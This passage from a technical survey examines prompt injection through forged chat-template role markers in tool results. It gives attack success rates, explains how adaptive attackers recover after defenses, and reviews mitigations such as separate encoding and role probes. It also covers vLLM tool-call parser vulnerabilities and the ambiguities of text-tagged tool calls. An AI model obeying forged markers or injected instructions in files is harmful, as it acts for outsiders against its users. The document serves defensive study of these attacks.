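The matched version is there because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a longer sequence might change a model's behaviour by itself. The researchers define the gap as the difference in attack success between the two versions of equal length. For GLM-4.5, on cases where the attacker wants a harmful action, it comes to:

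```text
gap = success(matched) − success(split)
    = 71.1 − 11.1
    = 60.0 percentage points
```

The reserved version succeeded in 71.5% of cases, so the extra tokens lowered the attacker's success rate by only 0.4 points. Nearly all of the difference comes from the reserved tokens. Both versions contain identical text, so no text-based filter could tell them apart.

| Model | Reserved (%) | Matched (%) | Split (%) | No markers (%) | Gap (points) |
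|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |

These are averages over three to five runs on 400 cases. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B (a ByteDance model), attacks with split markers worked less well than attacks with no markers.

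Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8.1 points on harmful actions and 0.5 on data theft, the latter indistinguishable from zero. On this model, the attack's success depends mostly on the markers' text. Altering that text slightly, without changing the number of tokens, lowered success by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and by less than 10 on every other model. Qwen3-8B reasons in writing before it acts, and it can apparently infer from the text that a new turn has begun. With the reasoning switched off, the split version's success fell from 75.3% to 35.8% and the gap widened to 49.8 points.

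Another experiment tested why reserved tokens influence the model by leaving every token in place and replacing only the embedding at each marker's position. On Llama-3.1, using the average of the marker's subword embeddings cut attack success from 98.2% to 58.4%, but using the embedding of an unrelated reserved token cut it only to 96.1%. The model had evidently learned to respond to reserved tokens in general, and it hardly mattered which one was used.

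Models seem to learn to treat reserved markers as genuine during instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Raw models do not end their turns properly, so Zhan and colleagues could not count successful attacks on them. Instead they fed each model the same prompt up to the point where it would name a tool, and compared its scores for the attacker's tool and the user's. They did this for three pairs of models, each before and after tuning. With reserved markers, none of the raw models gave the attacker's tool a meaningful advantage, and two scored it lower than the user's. All three tuned models scored it higher, by amounts that ranged from slight in Seed-OSS-36B to large in Qwen3-1.7B. This is probably because reserved markers appear in tuning data only where a turn really changes, so the model sees no forged ones.

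The effect is smaller in complete agent tasks, where the attack has to keep working over several steps. On 409 AgentDojo pairings, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, splitting the markers cut attack success against Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%. Splitting them did no measurable harm to ordinary work. Without an attack, the tool results for Llama-3.1 and the other models contain no markers to split, so the models receive the same tokens as before.

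### Why an earlier study found no effect

Deng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in February 2026, that forged templates depend on syntax that looks like tags and not on special tokens. When they split the role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, the probability that the model would call the attacker's tool fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Their main result was an automated search for effective forged templates, which succeeded in an average of 79.76% of AgentDojo cases across seven closed models. They also examined 942 commercial agents and reported more than 70 vulnerabilities, which the vendors confirmed.

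Zhan and colleagues repeated this measurement on their own cases and got nearly the same result for Qwen3-8B, a drop of 0.14 points. But when they ran the model and counted successful attacks, the same splitting lowered the attack success rate by 54 points. The earlier study had kept only cases in which the attack already succeeded. The probability started above 99% in all of them, and a measure that starts so close to its maximum can miss a large effect. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it dropped from 95.5% to 55.7%.

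The replication points to a second weakness. Zhan and colleagues measured the probability after supplying the start of a tool call, so a call was already under way. Their measurement therefore cannot capture cases where a model reads split markers and makes no call.

### The tool markers that the standard option misses

Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens`, the obvious remedy for the authority that reserved tokens carry, does not fully cover tool calls.

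A tokenizer's configuration lists the tokens that developers added to the vocabulary and declares each one special or not. The option splits only the special ones. Many model families declare their turn markers special but not the markers around tool calls and tool results, so the tool markers stay single tokens when they appear in untrusted text. The tokenizer raises no error, and an operator who tests the option on a turn marker will see it work.

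Developers may declare these tokens non-special to keep them visible to tool-call parsers. A parser often has to find the tool markers in the model's output text, and Hugging Face's tokenizers can drop special tokens when they produce that text. If this is the reason, a setting that makes output easier to parse also weakens the defense against forged markers in the input.

To see how common the problem is, Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. These models use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option leaves intact at least one tool marker that an outsider could place in a message. The count includes the markers around a model's reasoning.

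| Model | Tool and reasoning markers that the option leaves whole |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 |
| GLM-4.5 | 10 |
| Qwen3 | 6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 6 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 5 |
| Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | 0 |

Attacks that use only these leftover markers are weaker. They can imitate the end of one tool result and the start of another, but not a new user turn. Their success rate was about 51 points below that of a forged system turn on GLM-4.5 and about 25 points below on Qwen3-8B. Reserved encoding still made a difference of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models tested.

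Zhan and colleagues propose a repair similar to Mistral's approach. The server encodes trusted and untrusted text separately, using a copy of the tokenizer for the untrusted text that cannot recognise any markers, whether or not its configuration declares them special. The repair needs no retraining, and it changed none of the tokens in 545 ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. A document that quotes markers, such as a manual on chat templates, keeps its text, but the markers are encoded as ordinary subwords.

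The server must know which parts of the prompt are untrusted, and careless shortcuts can damage the text. One shortcut, calling the tokenizer's inner component directly, drops leading spaces and returns nothing for an emoji. A developer who tests it only on markers will miss these errors. Kimi K2 needs a special version of the encoder because its tool markers are part of the basic vocabulary.

### What correct encoding leaves open

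Correct encoding removes the reserved token, but an attacker can adapt. Against a fixed set of six variations, correct encoding cut the attacker's best success rate on GLM-4.5 from 72.0% to 26.3%, but an attacker who could search more widely got back to 70.4%. On Llama-3.1, it cut the rate from 98.0% to 52.8%, and the wider search brought it back to 92.2%. Across the four models tested, the wider search came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended rate. Zhu and colleagues had already found that removing special tokens from the input does not fully protect a model against users trying to extract forbidden content. An operator should still encode untrusted text correctly, because doing so takes little effort and stops the simplest attack, but cannot treat it as a security boundary.

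Newer models are still vulnerable to forged role markers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with forged markers that should reach them only as ordinary text. The paper compared how often a model complied with the attacker's request when the real user made it and when it appeared in a tool result, rather than using the usual success rate. On AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of requests from the user and 47.8% of those in tool results. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 28.6% and 29.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, following injected requests about 63% as often as real ones.

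These results come from an unusually permissive setup that inserted the attacker's text into the tool result without escaping any of it. By default, AgentDojo writes tool results in YAML, another plain-text notation for structured data, and escapes some characters. With that default, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on Claude Opus 5. When the researchers switched the tool results to JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the attack worked on Opus 5 again, at 84% of the rate for genuine requests. The notation of a tool result can therefore decide whether an attack succeeds, even though neither notation is related to the model's own markers. YAML is not necessarily safe, since a more persistent attacker might have found a version that worked there too.

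In the researchers' own test environment, more than 95% of attacks succeeded against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, against which 72.5% succeeded. The tasks help explain why these rates are so much higher than the single-digit rates for recent models in the public competition and in browser tests. Here the attacker asked for ordinary errands, such as forwarding an email, that a user might well request. Ye and colleagues say a model can resist an injection either by recognising that the text came from a tool or by recognising a familiar kind of attack. A model that relies on recognising familiar attacks will refuse to send a password file to a stranger but will still forward an email at a stranger's request.

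Edelman and colleagues also asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool, testing misleading style and forged structure separately. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong about text written in the style of another role, but forged markers around random web text fooled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes about style than about markers. An attack that imitates both can exploit either weakness, which helps to explain why it worked on models with different weaknesses.

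This partly answers *Same Bytes*, where split markers did much worse. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed block of forged text for each model to isolate the effect of the encoding. Edelman and colleagues designed theirs to be convincing, with an imitation of the model's reply before the false request. The two findings are compatible because a reserved token makes a crude forgery much more effective, but a convincing forgery can work without one.

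### Training and building models to know who is speaking

Developers train models to prioritize the system message over user messages, and user messages over tool results. A model that mistakes a forged user turn for a real one gives it the user's authority, so these forgeries are more useful to attackers when the model obeys its users more reliably.

Edelman and colleagues show that telling real markers from forged ones is not a hard computation. They construct by hand a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only two layers that does it perfectly. To find out who sent a message, the network gives a score to each earlier word. With the constants left out, word number j receives:

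```text
score(j) = role(j) + real(j) + η × fake(j)
```

Here role(j) is 1 if the word is the name of a role, such as "user" or "tool". The second term is 1 if a genuine marker comes just before the word, and the third is 1 if a forged marker does. The network takes the role from the highest-scoring word, or from the last of them if several tie. Forged markers have no effect when η is 0 and work as well as genuine ones when η is 1.

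If the training conversations contain no forged markers, fake(j) is always 0. Every value of η then gives the same output, so training does not favour the safe value. Real models are far larger and may learn other rules, but the same problem applies because several ways of tracking roles work perfectly on ordinary conversations and differ only under attack.

Adding attacks to the training data helps against those attacks. A two-layer toy model trained on clean conversations identified roles by content. Further training on examples with misleading content made it rely on structure instead. But it did not learn to distinguish real markers from forged ones, so forged markers now caused it to misidentify roles, which they had not done before.

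The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B separately against forged markers and against misleading style. Training against forged markers worked well on forged markers the model had not seen, but did nothing against misleading style. Training against misleading style worked well on new examples of misleading style, but it raised accuracy on only a few kinds of forged marker, to 36.2% at most, and gave no protection against forged versions of Qwen's own markers. A developer who trains against only one of the two attacks could easily mistake the improvement for general protection.

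Other training methods, including StruQ and SecAlign, teach a model to ignore instructions that appear in its data. Zhan and colleagues suggest running their comparison on such models to find out whether the training stops a model from treating reserved tokens as authoritative or only from responding to familiar cues. Their published tests cover ordinary instruction-tuned models and do not answer this question.

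Changes to the model's architecture look more promising in principle. ASIDE, for example, would rotate the embeddings of everything in report.txt, including a forged marker. Related designs add a role label to every token, leave numerical gaps between messages, or give each role its own stream of tokens. Their developers report better resistance to injection, but Edelman and colleagues note that none of these related designs has been tested against forged markers.

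Their own proposal leaves the model unchanged and detects when it mistakes tool output for something else. The server has a record of which text came from a tool, so it only needs to find out how the model classifies that text. Asking the model is slow, and an attacker can include an instruction about how to answer. The researchers instead trained probes, like those of Ye and colleagues, to read from the model's internal activity whether it treats each token as tool output. If part of report.txt registers as something else, the server raises an alarm. The probes worked best when the researchers trained them on conversations made of random tokens, with no examples of attacks. These probes separated clean conversations from successful forgeries almost perfectly, and at false-alarm rates below 1% they caught more attacks than probes trained on actual injections.

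According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses similar probes to flag injected instructions in Claude Opus 5. Role probes are designed to detect confusion about roles, so they miss cases where the model follows a plain request in report.txt while correctly recognizing it as part of a file.

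## Parsers written for each model family: the vLLM vulnerabilities

Open-weight models need family-specific software for their output as well as their input. The tool-call parser in an inference server such as vLLM processes text that an outsider may have influenced, and it runs before any guard checks the call. In 2025 and 2026, the vLLM project fixed several vulnerabilities in its parsers and the surrounding code.

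### How vLLM reads a call

Applications talk to vLLM in OpenAI's or Anthropic's format, whichever model is running. The models themselves write in whatever notation they learned in training, so the server has to translate. Meta's small Llama 3.2 models, for example, write calls as a Python list. In the running example, the model's output would be:

```text
[read_file(path='report.txt')]
```

The parser turns this into the structure that OpenAI's Chat Completions API would return:

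```json
{
  "id": "call_1",
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": "{\"path\": \"report.txt\"}"
  }
}
```

Other families need different code to reach the same result. Olmo 3 also writes Python-style calls, but on separate lines inside XML tags, and its parser accepts both `true` and `True`. Kimi K2 puts the function's name inside the call's identifier. Salesforce's xLAM models write JSON in several wrappings, including an ordinary code block, and their parser has to recognise them all. vLLM's *Tool Calling* notes that developers of Python-style models have not agreed on tokens to mark where a call starts and ends. The Llama 3.2 models write no such tokens, so the parser can recognise a call only by its syntax.

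The operator chooses the parser with `--tool-call-parser` when starting the server. Another setting, `--enable-auto-tool-choice`, lets the model decide when to call tools, and some models also need a replacement chat template. Operators can also load their own parsers as plugins. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Tool call parser type reference* warns that with the wrong parser, the server may miss calls or return malformed ones.

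vLLM's guide listed 25 parsers in August 2026. The number in the source code has grown quickly: version 0.10.0, from the summer of 2025, had 17 parser classes, and version 0.14.0 had 30, under 31 names. All of them build on a common base class, which leaves two methods for each parser's author to write. One reads a complete response and the other reads a response as it arrives in pieces. Every new family therefore brings two new pieces of code that find calls in the same text.

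Constrained decoding could prevent some malformed input from reaching the parser, but vLLM doesn't always apply it. If the application requires a call, either to a particular function or to any of them, vLLM forces the arguments to fit the schema. If the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM does this only when at least one tool has `strict: true` and the selected parser supports the feature. Otherwise the parser has to handle unconstrained output.

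### A parser that ran arguments as code

The most serious of the fixed flaws, CVE-2025-9141, was in the parser for Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model. (CVE numbers identify publicly known vulnerabilities.) Qwen3-Coder writes its calls in a notation like XML, with each argument's value as plain text between two tags. In JSON, `5` is a number and `"5"` is a string, but plain text between tags doesn't show the value's type, so the parser has to look it up in the tool's schema and convert the text.

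In the running example, the schema gives the type of `path` as string, so there is nothing to convert. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, the parser passed an argument's value to Python's `eval` when the schema left out its type or the parser did not recognise the type. `eval` runs a string as Python code and returns the result. The parser's author presumably used it because it turns the text of a list into a list, but it also runs a program if the string contains one.

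An attacker who could get the model to write code as an argument could therefore run that code on the inference server. The attack worked only if tool calling was on, the operator had selected the `qwen3_coder` parser, and the argument had no recognised type. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and explains that it is not rated critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That reasoning suits a chatbot better than an agent, whose arguments can also depend on web pages and files that outsiders wrote.

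A guard would not have helped, because the code ran while the server was still parsing the call, before a guard could refuse it. Sandboxing the executor would not have helped either, because the code ran on the machine that served the model.

According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*, vLLM added the parser in July 2025, and the flaw was disclosed and patched on 20 August. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. Programmers have known for decades not to use `eval` on untrusted text, and Python includes a safer function, `ast.literal_eval`, that reads numbers, strings and lists but does not run code.

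### A regular expression with too many ways to match

CVE-2025-48887 was in the parser for Python-style calls, which used a regular expression to decide whether a model's output was a call. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a pattern with repetitions nested inside other repetitions. The nesting matches the structure of the text, in which a list of calls contains lists of arguments.

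Nested repetition can make a failed match extremely slow. If the inner and outer repetitions can both match the same characters, the text can be divided between them in many ways, and the matching software may try every one before the match fails. In the worst case, each extra character doubles the work, so N characters take about 2^N steps. A request that triggers this occupies the server until the match ends or someone stops it. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0, and its severity score is 6.5.

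The repair in version 0.9.0 brought the worst case down from 2^N to N² steps. For a computer that does a billion steps per second, the difference looks roughly like this:

| Length of text | 2^N steps | N² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 characters | 1 second | about a microsecond |
| 50 characters | 13 days | a few microseconds |
| 100,000 characters | never finishes | 10 seconds |

The last row shows why the repair is incomplete. According to the advisory, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-48887* (2025), the new expression "may still be problematic". Code that reads the text once from left to right, tracking open brackets, would avoid the problem.

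### Two crashes outside the parsers

Two other flaws let a single request crash a worker, the process that runs the model. Neither was in a tool-call parser.

The first, which Rapid7 lists as CVE-2026-44222, involves models that read images and video. When a user sends a picture, the server puts reserved tokens in the sequence as placeholders and keeps the picture's dimensions in a separate list. Before the model runs, vLLM counts the placeholders and looks up the dimensions for each. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026) explains that a message containing only text could spell out a placeholder, and the server would treat it as a real one. Because there was no picture, the list of dimensions was empty, so the lookup failed, and nothing caught the error. In some deployments the worker shut down until someone restarted it.

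Two engineers at Ant Group found this flaw in version 0.10.0, using Qwen2.5-VL. It affected every version from 0.6.1 to 0.19.1, and version 0.20.0 fixed it. Checking the list's length before the lookup would prevent the crash, but typed text could still become a reserved token. Encoding untrusted text separately, which Zhan and colleagues propose as a defense against forged role markers, would also remove the cause.

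The second crash came from tool declarations. For constrained decoding, vLLM passes the tool's schema to a compiler written in C++. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2023* (2026), vLLM did not first check two of the schema's fields, `type` and `pattern` (a regular expression that a string must match). An unknown type or a malformed expression caused an error in the compiler that crashed the worker, and other users of the server got errors until someone restarted it. The person who reported the flaw tried to run code this way but did not succeed.

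| Flaw | Where it was | Cause | Effect | Versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9141 | Qwen3-Coder parser | `eval` on values of unknown type | attacker's code runs on the server | 0.10.0 to 0.10.1 | 0.10.1.1 |
| CVE-2025-48887 | Python-style parser | nested repetition in a regular expression | server slows or stalls | 0.6.4 to before 0.9.0 | 0.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-44222 | image and video handling | typed text becomes a reserved token; no length check | worker crashes | 0.6.1 to 0.19.1 | 0.20.0 |
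| PYSEC-2026-2023 | schema handling | unchecked `type` and `pattern` fields | worker crashes | 0.8.0 to 0.8.5.post1 | 0.9.0 |

### Failures with nobody attacking

Inference servers also misread tool calls in ordinary use. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) set out to study how agents recover when a tool fails. They ran the same tasks on three popular servers (vLLM, llama.cpp and SGLang) and on an engine that Woo had written. Some of the largest differences they found were unrelated to recovery.

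In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, llama.cpp could not parse the model's tool calls in 34 of 85 requests and returned an error each time. vLLM and SGLang rejected the next request when the conversation history contained several calls in one turn. vLLM's guide lists such parallel calls as unsupported for Llama 3, but the model writes them anyway. On one benchmark, these errors ended 137 runs on llama.cpp, 134 on vLLM and 120 on SGLang. The three servers scored between 0.34 and 0.41 with this model, where 1 means that every task ended in the correct state, while Woo's engine scored between 0.81 and 0.85.

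That engine had parsing faults too. The chat template for Qwen2.5-7B shows the model an example call with doubled braces, and the model copied them. The engine's parser found no calls in 1,734 replies until Woo and colleagues fixed it. The llama.cpp parser had recovered the same calls. The two parsers gave different results for the same text, but the difference was harmless in this case.

Another fault appeared when Qwen3-32B had to write a file path containing Korean characters. At one rare character, the model's most likely next token was the reserved token that opens a new turn, with a probability of 28%, compared with 7% for the correct character. Woo's engine emitted the reserved token, which ended the turn, and the agent treated the broken call as its final answer. In llama.cpp the model had a similar preference, but a grammar blocked the reserved token, so the call was well-formed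 but the path was missing one character.

The well-formed call is the more worrying of these two outcomes for security, though the researchers don't discuss it in those terms. A valid call with a slightly wrong path may open or overwrite another file, and a schema that only requires a string will accept it, whereas a broken call does nothing. The fix to Woo's engine blocks nearly all reserved tokens while a Qwen-style call is open. With the fix, the request that had failed produced the complete, correct path.

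### One model, many hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, has tested how much the choice of host matters. It sells access to the model through its own API, but because the weights are public, many other companies sell access to the same model. Users complained that its tool calls worked better in some places than in others. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests and measures two things. Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls whose arguments fit the schema. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model makes calls on the same requests as Moonshot's API. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's API also made) with recall (the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made):

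```text
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Moonshot's API scored only 84% on average when Moonshot compared it with itself, because the model's output is partly random. Moonshot therefore treats anything above 80% as normal. These are some of the results for Kimi-K2-0905 from November 2025:

| Host or server | Calls | Calls that fit the schema | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
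|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% | (reference) |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.7% | at least 80% |
| Nebius | 644 | 544 | 84.5% | 50.6% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 928 | 73.1% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 911 | 72.0% | at least 80% |

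A host can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Every call from Groq fitted its schema, but Groq's model often made calls where Moonshot's did not, or made none where Moonshot's did. On schema accuracy, nine of the 16 entries in the full results scored at least 96.7% and six scored between 72% and 76%. The second group includes both open-source servers, so the commercial hosts in it may have been running one of them without adding much. Moonshot has a commercial interest in showing that its own API works best, but it published half of the test requests along with the program that scores them, and several competitors matched its accuracy.

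The figure for vLLM had been far worse. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* tells how an engineer first ran the test on version 0.11.0 and got only 218 valid calls, where Moonshot's API had produced almost 1,300. The engineer traced the losses to three mismatches between the server and the model:

- Kimi's template has an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only those options that its code names explicitly. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
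- vLLM converted empty messages into a list with one empty item. Kimi's template expected a string, and printed the list's source code into the prompt.
- Kimi's format puts the function's name in the call's identifier, after a fixed prefix. When the history contained identifiers in another system's style, the model sometimes imitated them and left out the prefix. vLLM's parser split the identifier at a full stop, found none, and threw away the whole call.

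Moonshot fixed the first two problems by changing the files it publishes with the model, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM for the first and third. Moonshot's API never had the third problem because it renames old identifiers before passing them to the model. Moonshot advises other hosts to do the same.

After the repairs, vLLM's trigger similarity rose to 83.6%, about the same as when Moonshot's API is compared with itself. But 318 of vLLM's 1,325 calls still failed validation. Among them, the engineer found calls to tools that the request had not declared, such as an image generator that appeared only in the earlier conversation. Czapla found the same behaviour in Claude, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot's API prevents it with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the declared tools. vLLM had nothing comparable at the time. Its current strict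 mode constrains a call's arguments, but the guide includes no guarantee about the tool's name when the model is free to choose.

So a developer who tests an agent on Moonshot's API and then moves it to a cheaper host may lose a security check without changing any code. The size of this risk is unclear because the test results don't separate failures involving undeclared tools from ordinary mistakes in the arguments.

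In 2026 Moonshot replaced the test with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6. Its paper *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between Moonshot's own API and other hosts are widespread, and that wrong sampling settings cause many of them. The company now gives hosts early access to new models so they can test their software before release, and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang on fixes.

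### Which bugs come from the formats

Differences between formats clearly caused most of the failures that involved no attacker. Kimi's missing turn marker, its lost identifiers and the rejected Llama histories all arose because server code written for one set of conventions was used with a model that followed another. These bugs would have been unlikely if every model wrote calls and identifiers in the same way.

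The vulnerabilities are harder to blame on differences between formats. Using `eval` on untrusted text and writing a regular expression that backtracks for days are ordinary coding errors, found in other software long before language models. But the formats did create the opportunities for them. JSON arguments arrive with their types, so a JSON parser has less need to guess them, and a parser could use a simpler pattern to find calls if the format put clear markers around each one. Qwen3-Coder's notation means the model doesn't have to escape text as JSON requires, but developers have to write code to restore the types.

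Differences between model families contributed even less to the two crashes. The schema flaw was in code that handles JSON Schema, the part of tool calling that providers agree on most. The placeholder flaw came from putting control tokens and user text in one sequence, which nearly all chat models do.

Separate implementations don't guarantee different mistakes, either. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. Different teams wrote the engines, but the mix of symptoms and causes was similar across them, with correlations above 0.5. The bugs cover every part of the engines and date from before December 2024, when vLLM had fewer tool parsers. The similarity suggests that another team writing a parser would make the same kinds of error, though not necessarily the same error in the same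 place.

Separate parsers limit how many operators one error can affect. The `eval` flaw exposed only operators who had selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, while the schema flaw did not depend on which family's parser the operator had chosen. But a parser that only one family uses has fewer users and reviewers, and vLLM has added such parsers so quickly that careful review is difficult.

vLLM could also share more code between families without asking any of them to change format. Finding the calls in a model's output has to differ from one family to the next, but turning a piece of text into a number or a list does not. With one tested converter in the base class, the author of the Qwen3-Coder parser would have had no reason to reach for `eval`.

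## Tool calls written as plain text with tags an application invents

Some applications describe a text pattern for tool calls in their prompt and search each reply for it, instead of using a provider's function calling or a parser for the model's own notation. The model may never have seen the chosen tags in training. These tags have no reserved tokens, so the model writes the same ordinary tokens whether it is making a call or quoting one.

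### From ReAct's action lines to XML-style tags

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described an early version of the scheme. They wrote a few examples by hand, in which labelled lines alternate between thoughts, actions and observations, and put them in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google language model. The model continued the pattern without further training. Software ran each action and added the result as the next observation. In this style, the running example might look like this:

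```text
Thought: I need to read the report before I can summarise it.
Action: read_file[report.txt]
```

The format is easy to read, and Yao and colleagues showed that a person can correct the agent by editing its thoughts. In their question-answering tests, the model could only search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or give its answer, so a misread action could do little harm.

Coding agents have more dangerous tools and much longer arguments, such as whole programs. Several of them adopted tags in the style of XML, which can enclose any number of lines. In the format that *Cline System Prompt* documents for Cline, an open-source coding agent, the tool's name is the outer tag and each argument has a tag of its own:

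```xml
<read_file>
<path>report.txt</path>
</read_file>
```

OpenHands, another coding agent, has a similar format for models that lack function calling. Its converter adds the instructions and a long worked example to the prompt, then uses a regular expression to find the call in the model's reply. It returns the result in a user message that starts with a line naming the tool. The contents of report.txt therefore arrive under the user's role, and only that line of plain text shows that they came from a file.

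### Who has moved to function calling

Kilo Code's *Native Function Calling* dates the XML-style technique to about 2023 and credits Anthropic with first using it at scale. Kilo Code, also a coding agent, offered function calling by October 2025 but left it off by default for nearly all models. At about the same time, Baumann's *Cline v3.35* announced that Cline was replacing XML-style calls with JSON schemas for newer models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5. Cline's *v3.54.0* (2026) extended this to models that run locally through Ollama.

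Roo Code, a similar agent, moved fastest. On 18 December 2025, it made function calling the default for models that support it and kept XML as a setting (Roo Code, 2025). Four days later, Roo Code's *Release v3.37.0* (2025) deprecated that setting and forced function calling for new tasks. Some users complained on Roo Code's blog that they had to stay on an old version because they had trouble using function calling through Amazon's Bedrock service.

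Other projects use both function calling and text calls. According to CodeDocs Vault, OpenHands uses function calling for a list of models that includes recent Claude, GPT and Gemini versions, and converts calls to text for the rest. ZeroClaw, an open-source agent, chooses the format by provider, as its *Tool Calling Architecture* describes. But Strix, an agent for security testing, uses only text calls, according to *Tool calling formats*, a comparison of 11 agent projects.

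The developers said they moved to function calling mostly for reliability and cost. Kilo Code reports that providers can reuse 80–85% of input tokens from their cache with XML-style calls on models like GPT-5, and more than 90% with function calling. Baumann puts Cline's saving at about 15% of tokens. In November 2025, Roo Code also stopped looking for XML-style calls in replies while function calling is active. This matters for security because an agent that kept both parsers running would have a second, unnecessary way to turn text into an action.

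### Why some developers prefer text

Text calls work with any model that follows instructions well enough. According to Kilo Code, many models below about 4 to 7 billion parameters have no training in function calling, and many services that advertise compatibility with OpenAI's API implement it partly or incorrectly. Text calls also avoid the server's tool-call parser and its bugs. The text mode of ppxai, for example, needs none of vLLM's parser settings.

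Plain-text tool calls are also easy to debug because anyone can read them in the reply. Strix closes the connection as soon as the model finishes its one permitted call, so it never pays for whatever the model would have written next.

The strongest technical argument for this format is that a model can write long code between tags without the escaping JSON requires. OpenAI's custom tools exist for the same reason. Some models now learn a tagged notation in training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a technical report on a model for personal devices, describes XML-style calls in which strings appear unescaped and only lists and objects use JSON.

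Avoiding JSON removes only one layer of escaping, though. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls and found that the software between the agent and the shell often changed the text, which tags would not have prevented. Of 426 calls that failed with a parse error, 306 had been valid when the model wrote them. In one common case, where a wrapper merged pairs of backslashes, about 81% of the affected calls ran the wrong action without reporting an error.

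There is little direct evidence on whether text calls make prompt injection easier. *InjecAgent* compares formats, but the models' training also differed, so it doesn't settle the question. A stronger argument against text calls is that parsing them involves guesswork.

### Calling, quoting and copying

When the application finds a call to `read_file` in a reply, the model may be making that call, quoting one, perhaps because the user asked how the agent works, or repeating a passage from report.txt, whose author put the tags there. A regular expression can't distinguish these cases because the characters are identical. With function calling, a quoted call normally stays in the reply's text, while a real call arrives in a separate field.

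OpenHands's converter could turn a quoted example into a real tool call, even without an attack. It tells the model's server to stop generating as soon as the closing function tag begins, because the model should write nothing after a call. If a user asks the model to explain the format and it writes an example, the reply stops partway through the explanation. The converter then completes the tag and treats the example as a call.

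The developers of ZeroClaw changed their parser because of this ambiguity. When the parser found no tagged calls in a reply, it used to extract any JSON and run whatever looked like a call. One automated test required this behavior for a reply that announced a new file and then gave the JSON for writing it. The developers removed this fallback and reversed the test, so the same reply must now produce no calls. They explain in a code comment that JSON in an email, file or web page could otherwise imitate a tool call.

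Requiring tags prevents the agent from running JSON that merely resembles a call, such as an example from a programming manual, but it doesn't guarantee the comment's other claim, that "only the LLM's intentional tool calls are executed". ZeroClaw's tags are public, so an outsider can include them in report.txt. If the model copies the passage word for word, the parser will find a properly tagged call. A tag containing a new random number for each conversation would be harder to plant in advance, although the model could still write it when quoting.

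ZeroClaw's *Tool Execution* (2026) also shows how hard it is to keep such a rule while supporting many models. The parser accepts four spellings of its XML-style tag, specially labelled code blocks, and a notation from the GLM models that has no enclosing tags. Each addition lets another model use tools, but also adds another way for the parser to treat ordinary text as a call.

### What the parser has to decide

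A call can be cut short when one of its arguments contains the text that marks the end of a call. According to the documentation for SGLang, an inference server, a stop string inside an argument can cause the server to return a call that is missing part of its content but is still valid JSON and fits the schema. The response also reports a normal ending. In OpenHands, the same problem occurs when the agent writes a file that contains the OpenHands closing tag. The reply stops in the middle of the file, and the converter closes the call. The converter only recognizes arguments that have both an opening and a closing tag, so it drops the unfinished one. If the schema requires that argument, the converter raises an error, but if the argument is optional, the call goes ahead without it. In a tool that deletes files, the lost argument might be the one that limited the deletion to a single folder.

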